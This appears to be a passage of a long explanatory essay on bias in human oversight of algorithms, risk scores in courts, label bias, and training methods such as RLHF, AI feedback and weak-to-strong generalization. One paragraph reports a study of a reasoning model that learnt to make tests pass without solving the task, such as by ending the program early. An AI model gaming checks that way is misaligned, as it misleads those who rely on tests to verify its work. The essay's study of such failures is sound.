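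The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers assigned the background, so it must have caused the difference. The effect was about the same for algorithmic and human advice, so it doesn't seem to be specific to AI.

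The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. It again found no automation bias, but also no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

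That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it had no group of officials who hadn't heard of the scandal. Officials may be better at such decisions than other citizens, or they may have guessed what the experiment was about. The earlier result could also have been partly due to chance. So selective adherence appeared in one of the two experiments that tested for it, but not in the one with real officials.

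### Judges and risk scores

American courts have more experience than most institutions with officials who can overrule an algorithm. Many use risk assessments, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime, based on facts such as a criminal record.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how people use risk scores in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked 554 online workers to predict the behaviour of real defendants from short profiles, and showed only some of them the risk score. Workers who saw the score made better predictions than the others, but worse ones than the score alone. The score also tended to push their predictions of risk up for Black defendants and down for white ones. A second set of experiments that year added decisions about loans. People again showed bias in how they used the algorithm and couldn't tell how accurate it was.

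Green and Chen randomly chose who saw the score, so they can conclude that showing it changed the predictions. Their evidence about race is weaker, because real defendants' profiles also differ in other ways. The participants were online workers, who don't have a judge's training or a judge's worry about who might reoffend.

Kentucky has calculated risk scores for defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. A 2011 law made the assessment mandatory and recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac calculated in a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by four, from 63% to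 67%.

The economist Alex Albright used the change to study why judges follow recommendations. If recommendations only helped judges predict risk, adding them should have changed nothing, because judges already had the scores. But a recommendation might also protect the judge. If she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, she can point out that the official advice was to release him. If judges value that protection, lenient decisions should have become more common wherever the new advice was lenient.

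Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases. This doesn't contradict the four-point rise, which concerns a different outcome and a wider group of defendants. Some judges therefore seem to have followed the advice because it reduced the consequences they would face for mistakes, which is a poor reason if the advice is wrong. But the data can't show what the judges were thinking. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it was the easiest option, or because they took it as a sign of what lawmakers wanted.

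Albright also found that the lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Such a gap can arise even if each judge responds to the recommendations in the same way for both groups. Suppose two judges each grant lenient bail to 40% of defendants with a certain score. The first sees 80 white defendants and 20 Black ones, and the second sees 20 white and 80 Black. After the recommendations arrive, the first judge raises her rate to 80% for everybody and the second ignores them. Across both courtrooms, 72% of white defendants now get lenient bail, compared with 48% of Black defendants.

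Albright reported both patterns in an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). Judges in whiter counties responded more to the new recommendations, and individual judges were more likely to overrule them for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Only the second pattern is selective adherence. The evidence for it is limited because "similar" means similar in the court's records, which leave out things a judge sees in the courtroom.

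The two patterns need different remedies. Training judges to notice their own prejudices might reduce the second, but it would not affect the first, which comes from judges disagreeing about whether to use the tool.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that Virginia judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggested that they had other goals. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

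One of the other goals was leniency toward young defendants. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges were systematically lenient with them, even though young people are especially likely to reoffend. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. A researcher who counted every departure from the risk score as an error would have included these decisions, even though the judges may have understood the risk and decided that something else mattered more.

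### When people know the advice comes from a machine

People may also judge advice by its source. Algorithm aversion, the unwillingness to accept advice or decisions from algorithms, is roughly the opposite error to automation bias. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates two causes. Some people believe the algorithm is less able than a person, while others dislike choosing it whatever its ability. The first group could change their minds after seeing its track record, but the second might not. The second group's dislike is not always irrational, since a defendant may reasonably want a person to decide his case.

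In the best-known experiments, which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when it had outperformed human forecasters. They were more forgiving of human mistakes. Three years later the same team found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. So letting people overrule a good system may be useful partly because it persuades them to use it at all.

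*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether the direction of an error matters as well as its source. The researchers gave 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the student's five answers were right, so the correct mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

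A teacher who simply accepted the 5 would be three points out.

| Original mark | Average remaining error when the label said "colleague" | When it said "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. The paper reports a difference of 22% after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, but the unadjusted averages in the table differ by only about 14%. For the lenient mark, the difference between the labels was small and could easily be chance. Under both labels, teachers left more of the error in place when correcting it meant lowering the mark.

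The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the word "AI" caused the difference, but the reason is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence in the AI. Yet teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice. No student's grade depended on the answer, and a teacher grading a real pupil might be less willing to leave a mark at 5.

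Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, looked at reviewers' general attitudes to AI. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and put errors in some of them. Workers could make a mistake by accepting a wrong figure (under-correction) or rejecting a correct one (over-correction).

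A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about AI and automation. Those who liked AI accepted more of the bad figures, while the sceptics rejected more of the good ones but were more accurate overall. This correlation held after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but sceptical people may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read tables.

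The sceptics also had an advantage because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of good suggestions, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. With four errors in seven, the sceptic is right 77% of the time and the enthusiast 73%. If only one suggestion in twenty is wrong, the enthusiast is right about 89% of the time and the sceptic about 80%. Hiring sceptics as checkers would therefore make sense for a system that is often wrong, but not for one that is usually right, unless its rare errors do much more harm than false alarms.

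Other parts of the experiment show that a reviewer's decision may have little to do with the evidence. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. Offering a bonus to the most accurate workers made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Workers may have judged each figure separately, or their opinion of AI may have been too settled for three examples to change.

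Reviewed labels like these often become training data. Workers who hadn't taken the attitude survey performed much like those who were favourable to AI, so an ordinary pool of reviewers may tend to leave errors in place. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the errors left after people corrected a machine's labels were more systematic than the errors people made when labelling from scratch, so adding reviewers would remove fewer of them.

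### Does the power to overrule make a system fair?

A person who makes the final decision on an AI system's advice can reduce discrimination if she recognises unfair advice and overrules it more often than fair advice. If she doesn't, her power to overrule may leave the unfairness unchanged or add to it. People who defend an AI system against charges of discrimination often reply that a human makes the final decision, but this defence depends on her recognising unfair advice and overruling it more often.

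Suppose a system flags a share $f_g$ of the people in group $g$ for investigation, and the supervisor upholds a share $a_g$ of those flags. Then she investigates a share $f_g a_g$ of the group, and the ratio between groups B and A is

$$\frac{f_B\,a_B}{f_A\,a_A} = \frac{f_B}{f_A}\times\frac{a_B}{a_A}.$$

The system's bias and the supervisor's bias multiply. In this table the two groups are equally likely to deserve investigation.

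| System flags (A, B) | Supervisor upholds (A, B) | People she investigates (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20% | 80%, 80% | 16%, 16% |
| 20%, 20% | 60%, 90% | 12%, 18% |
| 20%, 30% | 80%, 80% | 16%, 24% |
| 20%, 30% | 60%, 90% | 12%, 27% |
| 20%, 30% | 90%, 60% | 18%, 18% |

In the second row, the system is fair, but selective adherence makes the outcome unfair. In the third, the supervisor treats all flags alike, so she passes on the system's bias in full. She removes the disparity only in the last row, where she is more doubtful about flags for the group that the system over-flags. To do that, she has to know which group that is, and she can rarely tell from reviewing one case at a time. Equal percentages don't guarantee fairness, because she might still uphold the wrong flags within each group.

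An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre produced a result close to the third row. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some had a version that discriminated, and others had one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either version, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. With the fair version, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own preferences still had an effect. In interviews, participants prioritized their company's interests over fairness.

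Changing the system changed the outcome, which is good evidence for fixing a biased system before anyone supervises it. The comparison doesn't show that supervisors can never catch discrimination, because these professionals saw individual candidates rather than results by group.

### When an override adds something

Supervisors also have information that a system lacks. A risk score may not reflect a defendant's new job, or the fact that he missed his last hearing because he was in hospital. A judge who overrules the score for a reason like that is correcting it.

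There is some evidence that people overrule AI advice for good reasons. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a study of an algorithm that screens reports of child neglect in Pennsylvania. The staff who took the calls reduced the disparity between Black and white families that the algorithm's scores would have produced, as shown in the last row of the table. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a separate 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examined a period when a technical fault had given call workers some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family and evidently used it.

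In one American setting, economists found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm advising them when they overruled it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events. Such comparisons are difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Still, the differences between judges suggest that human discretion is too varied to support or oppose as a whole.

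A single override doesn't show whether it was made for a good reason. "I had a bad feeling about him" may express prejudice, or it may be an experienced judge's summary of something real. Written reasons help a little, since a court can check whether the defendant had a job, but a motivated reasoner can usually find a respectable reason. Comparing a supervisor's overrides with later outcomes is more informative, as is checking whether she accepts the same reason for both groups. That requires records of who overruled what, which may be missing. A researcher who interviewed 74 people in the pretrial system across eight American jurisdictions found that the officers who administer risk assessments can also overrule the recommendations, outside the courtroom and far from public scrutiny.

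The uncertainty matters to developers because an override looks like a correction. In the second row of the table, a developer who retrained the fair system on the supervisor's final decisions would teach it to flag 12% of group A and 18% of group B. If the supervisor then treated the new flags the same way, she would investigate about 7% of group A and 16% of group B. Leaving all overrides out of the training data would avoid this, but would also lose what the call workers in Pennsylvania knew about each family.

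## When is a system less biased than the people who trained it?

When an official decides two identical cases differently, at least one of her decisions is wrong. A system trained on thousands of her decisions may learn only what they have in common, and so decide both cases the same way. Psychologists tested this idea with simple formulas in the 1960s, and their results are still some of the best evidence that a machine can judge better than the person it learnt from.

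### A formula that beats the judge it copies

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged whether the same 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, predicting them as a weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scores. Although the fitting didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses, 86% of the formulas matched those diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the ratings and tested them on the rest, they still matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists 72% of the time.

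Researchers call this judgemental bootstrapping. It works because people are inconsistent, which Goldberg puts down to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. Suppose a judge's scores are 2 points too high on average and also vary at random with a standard deviation of 5. Her mean squared error is $2^2 + 5^2 = 29$. A perfect model of her average behaviour removes the random variation but keeps the bias, so its mean squared error is $2^2 = 4$.

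Adding the 2 points to every answer doesn't affect her ranking. But if she adds them only to answers that sound confident, she scores a confident answer above an equally good hesitant one only about 61% of the time, because the noise in her scores often outweighs her bias. The model scores the confident answer higher every time. If the confident answer is 3 points worse, she still prefers it 44% of the time, while the model never does. So removing the noise prevents mistakes when the difference in quality is larger than her bias, but makes them consistent when it is smaller. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model of several judges will also keep any misconceptions they share.

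The formula also loses whatever a judge knows that a weighted sum can't express. Researchers compare the gain and the loss with an equation for how well her judgements correlate with the truth:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{model}} = G R_e.$$

Here $R_s$ measures how closely a weighted sum reproduces her judgements, $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the truth, and $G$ is the correlation between those two sums. $C$ is the correlation between what each sum leaves unexplained, so it measures insight that her weighted sum misses. Goldberg's psychologists averaged $G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$. Departing from her own weighted sum lowered the typical psychologist's correlation with the truth by about 0.07, and the insight in those departures restored less than 0.05.

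The result holds well beyond psychiatry. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks. People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, compared with 0.64 for models of those judgements. The models' advantage was smaller when judges were experienced or had to work out the evidence for themselves instead of receiving it as numbers. The 0.64 is probably somewhat too high, because the models weren't tested on new cases.

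The formulas copied from judges may not capture anyone's expertise. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes describes formulas that gave each factor a random weight and kept only its direction, such as better grades counting in a student's favour. Across five sets of data, these did about as well on average as the formulas copied from judges, and formulas that weighted every factor equally did better. So the judges' main contribution may have been knowing which facts mattered and whether each counted for or against.

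The average of the 29 psychologists' ratings predicted the diagnosis better than a model of a typical psychologist did. It had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, and fitting a formula to it didn't raise the correlation, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

A reward model in RLHF is also a model of its judges, and it removes some of their noise in the same way. But Goldberg's formulas took only 11 numbers as input, so they couldn't have learnt to favour patients who flattered the psychologist. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so it can learn that raters like flattery.

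### Learning from what happened

A system can learn from results instead of people's opinions. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But a formula fitted to the survival times could predict survival from the features the doctors had noted in each biopsy.

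Bail decisions offer a much larger test. New York law lets judges consider only whether a defendant would miss court if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict this from records of past defendants (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, working paper 2017, published as an article in 2018). In new cases, judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

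As in other bail studies, nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may have jailed people who were more dangerous than their records suggested, and an algorithm that released those people would then perform worse in practice than the study estimates.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, and asked which of them to jail next. Stricter judges jailed a further 13% of all defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only a further 6.3%, in order of predicted risk. The comparison only adds jailings among people who had been released, so it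 doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done.

The paper's larger estimates do require that guess. The researchers estimate that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 41.8% fewer people without increasing missed dates. Both figures assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. The results were broadly similar under much more pessimistic assumptions, but the exact figures are less certain than the comparison between judges.

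They also used bootstrapping here, training an algorithm on the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. It beat the judges too, with roughly half the gain of the algorithm that predicted behaviour. The other half therefore seems to have come from learning what defendants actually did, and this half from making the judges consistent. Pooling many judges doesn't fully explain the gain from consistency, because algorithms that each learnt from a single judge also did better than the judges.

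### When the outcome carries the bias

Outcome data help only if they measure what people care about. A court can record a missed hearing regardless of who the defendant is, but an arrest depends on where the police are as well as on what someone did. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the term "label bias" for a systematic gap between the outcome of interest and the recorded outcome.

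More data can make this worse. Two people may have the same number of past arrests even though one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. She has probably committed fewer offences than the other, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhoods have little effect on crime itself, she is also less likely to offend again, yet she may be more likely to be arrested. Adding addresses to an algorithm's data will therefore make it better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime. A developer who tests it against arrest records will see only the improvement.

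*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

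The system learned this bias from the cost of care, which its developers had trained it to predict, and not from anyone's opinion of Black patients. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, which made them look healthier than they were. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the system predicted costs equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy on costs would not have revealed a problem. The paper also notes that predicting an outcome closer to medical need can reduce the bias.

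Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm for deciding whom to jail didn't use race, but 90.1% of the people it would have jailed were from minority groups, compared with 88.9% under the judges. A version limited to jailing no more people from each group than the judges did kept almost all of the reduction in missed court dates, but people had to choose to impose that limit.

### Rewards that a program can check

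For some tasks, developers of language models can replace the human rater with a program that compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs code to see whether it passes a set of tests. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for following a required format. This stage of training used no human ratings, and the model's accuracy on a maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

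Automated tests don't reward a confident tone or a compliment. But they can miss errors, as they did when Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, describe an OpenAI model that learnt during training to make tests pass without solving the problem, for instance by ending the program early. The people who wrote the tests had overlooked this possibility, so training rewarded it.

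Checkable rewards also don't replace everything a model learnt earlier. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a maths model from the Qwen family with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about maths, so training must have brought out habits the model already had. Random rewards did little for models from other families. If training can bring out useful habits from pretraining, it may also bring out biased ones.

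The greater limit is that most questions have no reference answer to check against. For example, a program can't check whether advice about a quarrel was fair, and sycophancy does much of its harm in cases like this.

### Feedback from another model

When a program can't check the answer, a language model can replace the human rater who compares answers, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In the original 2022 version, a model judged harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness.

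Anyone can read the principles, which is one attraction. AI feedback can also produce results that people like about as much as those from human feedback. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had people compare summaries from trained models with those from a model that had only imitated examples. People preferred the trained models' summaries 71% of the time when the training had used AI feedback and 73% when it had used human feedback. But these figures measure approval, so they can't show whether the AI feedback was less biased than the human raters.

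Models have their own biases when they judge answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when they swapped the order of the two answers. *Judging the Judges*, a larger 2024 study of 15 judge models, found that order effects varied by model and task and were strongest when the answers were close in quality. Developers can cancel a consistent preference for the first answer by having the model judge each pair twice, once in each order.

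Length is harder to deal with. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told one model to be either brief or wordy. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the same opponent, and the model's win rate rose from 23% when it was brief to 64% when it was wordy. Some of the longer answers may have been better. But when the researchers corrected the scores for length, their rankings of models agreed more closely with rankings from human votes. So the judge probably favoured length more than those voters did.

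Judges also tend to favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this preference on questions with checkable answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own answer anyway. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this tendency.

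Only some of these biases look inherited. Human raters also like long answers, so models could have picked up that preference from them and exaggerated it. People show order effects too, but these vary so much between models that simple copying is a poor explanation. Human raters did not teach GPT-4 to prefer its own prose. One likely cause is that a model acting as a judge favours text it can easily predict, which would include its own. In that case, replacing human raters with a model removes the effects of fatigue but adds a bias the raters didn't have.

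### Can a student learn past its teacher?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) examined what might happen when people have to train systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for this situation, the researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model, which it could not have done by simply copying it. It came close to GPT-3.5 when the researchers also encouraged it to favor its own confident answers. It recovered much less of its ability when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to RLHF.

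Later theory helps explain when this works. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur prove that, under certain conditions,

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement between them},$$

with all three measured as mean squared differences. The judge and her model from earlier fit this exactly. Her error was 29, the model differed from her by 25, and its error was 4. A student that can reproduce all of its teacher's mistakes gains nothing.

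This makes human teachers a harder case than GPT-2. Burns and colleagues warned that future models may find human errors especially easy to imitate because they will have been trained on so much human writing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adds that a student model gains more when its knowledge differs from its teacher's, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. A strong model might therefore avoid copying a tired rater's slips but reproduce a belief that most people share.

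### What people still choose

Each of these methods removes some human errors under particular conditions, but still requires people to make a decision that it can't make for them.

| Method | When it reduces bias | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the judge | Her errors are mostly random, or the model can't see what biases her | Which judges to copy and which facts to include |
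| Learning from outcomes | The record reflects the goal equally well for everyone | Which outcome to predict |
| Automatic checks | Passing is hard without doing the task properly | Which problems and tests to use |
| AI feedback | The judge's errors differ from those of the raters and the policy | Which principles and which judge |
| Weak-to-strong training | The student already knows the subject and doesn't easily copy the teacher's errors | Which labels to start from and how to test the result |

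One such choice is easier to examine than thousands of hurried ratings. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the problem to a single decision about what to predict, which a developer could change, but nobody could trace and change a preference spread across a million thumbs-up clicks in the same way.

But a single mistaken choice affects everyone the system scores. By industry estimates, tools like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied assess about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers describe cost as a convenient stand-in for health that seemed to work well, and a developer who was in a hurry, or whose clients cared mostly about cost, would have had little reason to look for another measure.

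## Can a system work out what people want in spite of their biases?

Training on outcomes works when somebody has recorded the right outcome, but no record shows what a person wants. Developers can only observe what people choose and say, and biases may distort both. Developers who know how these biases work may be able to correct for them. A friend who knows you always underestimate travel times will hear "I'll be there in ten minutes" and expect you in twenty. A system could similarly model how people err, then use the model to infer the preferences behind their choices.

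### Working backwards from a choice

Most attempts start from the noisy-rational, or Boltzmann, model of choice. It assumes that people tend to choose what they value most, but make random mistakes, mostly when the options are close in value. If option $a$ is worth $v(a)$ to a person, the probability that she picks it is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\alpha v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha v(b)}},$$

where the sum covers all her options. The number $\alpha$ measures how reliably she follows her own values. At $\alpha = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\alpha$ grows she gets closer to always picking the best option. (Many papers call this number $\beta$, which here already stands for optimisation pressure.) With two options and $\alpha = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

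Suppose a person picks cake over salad 60% of the time, and that $\alpha = 1$. Her odds of picking cake are 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. If only value affects her choices, cake is worth 0.41 more to her than salad. But if temptation adds 1 to cake's pull without adding to its value, salad is worth 0.59 more to her than cake, since $1 - 0.59 = 0.41$.

| What the system assumes about her | What it infers from the same choices |
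|---|---|
| She has no bias | Cake is worth 0.41 more |
| Temptation adds 1 to cake's pull | Salad is worth 0.59 more |
| Wanting to look healthy adds 1 to salad's pull | Cake is worth 1.41 more |
| She tends to pick what she values less ($\alpha = -1$) | Salad is worth 0.41 more |

All four assumptions predict that she will pick cake 60% of the time, so watching another thousand of her lunches wouldn't help the system choose between them.

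### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this problem into a general argument:

1. What a person does depends on what she wants and on how she turns her wants into actions. Her "planner" is the process that does this, and it includes all her biases.
2. An observer sees only her actions. With a suitable planner, any set of wants at all could have produced them.
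3. When several explanations fit equally well, the usual rule (Occam's razor) is to prefer the simplest. Here, the simplest explanation is the one that the shortest computer program can generate.
4. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.
5. The explanation that most of us would find reasonable is more complicated.
6. So preferring simple explanations doesn't lead to the reasonable one.

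The fourth step holds because every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Some absurd explanations are almost as short as this description. For example, she might want nothing and just happen to act this way, want to do exactly what she does and never make a mistake, or want to avoid everything she does and fail every time. Even the correct explanation has an absurd counterpart, in which her wants and her planner are both reversed. This version needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so a system that chose explanations for their simplicity could end up working against her.

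The fifth step is less secure. A reasonable explanation has to include a lot of detail about her biases, such as why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to reflect somebody's view of what counts as a mistake, which varies between cultures and individuals. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but call it a conjecture. The results they do prove depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could always design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest.

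The argument doesn't rely on a shortage of data. It assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

### What the missing assumption could be

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a mistake. One is that people usually do things that help them get what they want. This alone rules out the interpretation that a person wants to avoid everything she does.

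Other assumptions have good support from psychology. Someone who is afraid of giving in to temptation will often take precautions, such as asking a colleague not to leave cake on the next desk. That request suggests she would rather not have cake for lunch.

The system could also ask her what she wants. The argument still partly applies, because her answer is another piece of behaviour, and the system has to assume that she knows what she wants and is being honest. But that is a much smaller assumption than a full theory of her psychology, and it is often true. The system should still treat her answer with some caution. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases.

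So a developer has to make some assumption about how people err, but some assumptions are much better than others. Treating every choice as a true preference is one such assumption, and it is often a poor one.

### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a system that allows for temptation and false beliefs. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that arrives after a delay $d$ counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, \$100 today is worth more than \$110 tomorrow, which counts as only \$55. But \$110 in 31 days counts as \$3.44, while \$100 in 30 days counts as \$3.23. A person who discounts like this will plan to wait for the \$110, then change her mind on day 30 and take the \$100.

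In their main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she ends up there instead. If she had simply wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The system considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, and gives more weight to those that make the observed route likely.

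The researchers then gave it three trips by the same person, who went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. A version that ignored temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as a random slip. The full system gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 27 (54%) agreed that the person preferred the café, but such a small majority is weak support.

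People readily explained behaviour by temptation when they had a reason to. In another experiment, 120 people first saw two trips that suggested a preference for the café, then rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for a route like Alice's or Beth's. People who hadn't seen earlier trips were more likely to suggest a liking for one particular branch or a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer branch was open.

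All of these tests compare the system with other people's guesses, because nobody knows what an imaginary diner wanted. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard. The system also models only the biases its designers thought to include, so it will attribute the effects of any other bias to something else.

### Learning the bias from data

A developer who doesn't know which bias to include could try to learn it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who underestimates how long a paper will take. The student starts a month early, expecting to need two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that wrongly assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

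The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people moving around a grid in search of rewards. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were over- or underconfident. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers assumed that each person plans the same way on similar tasks. They also assumed either that the system knows what the person wanted in some tasks, or that the person is close to rational. They then measured how much reward the system could collect for each person by acting on the preferences it had inferred.

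| Approach | Share of the possible reward, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated person |
|---|---|
| Assume that people are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume that people are noisy-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the bias, knowing what people wanted in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Learn the bias, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

Learning the bias helped only with an extra assumption. Without one, the system did almost as badly as you would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

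The neural network also planned poorly. When the simulated people made no random mistakes, a system with an exact planner collected 87% to 99% of the reward even though it ignored their biases, and it always beat the version that had learnt the bias from examples where the people's wants were known. But with some of the people who made random mistakes, the system with the exact planner collected only about 9%. Better planning software might change this comparison. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is a more lasting problem because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, people probably have different biases in different tasks.

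### How accurate does the model of the person need to be?

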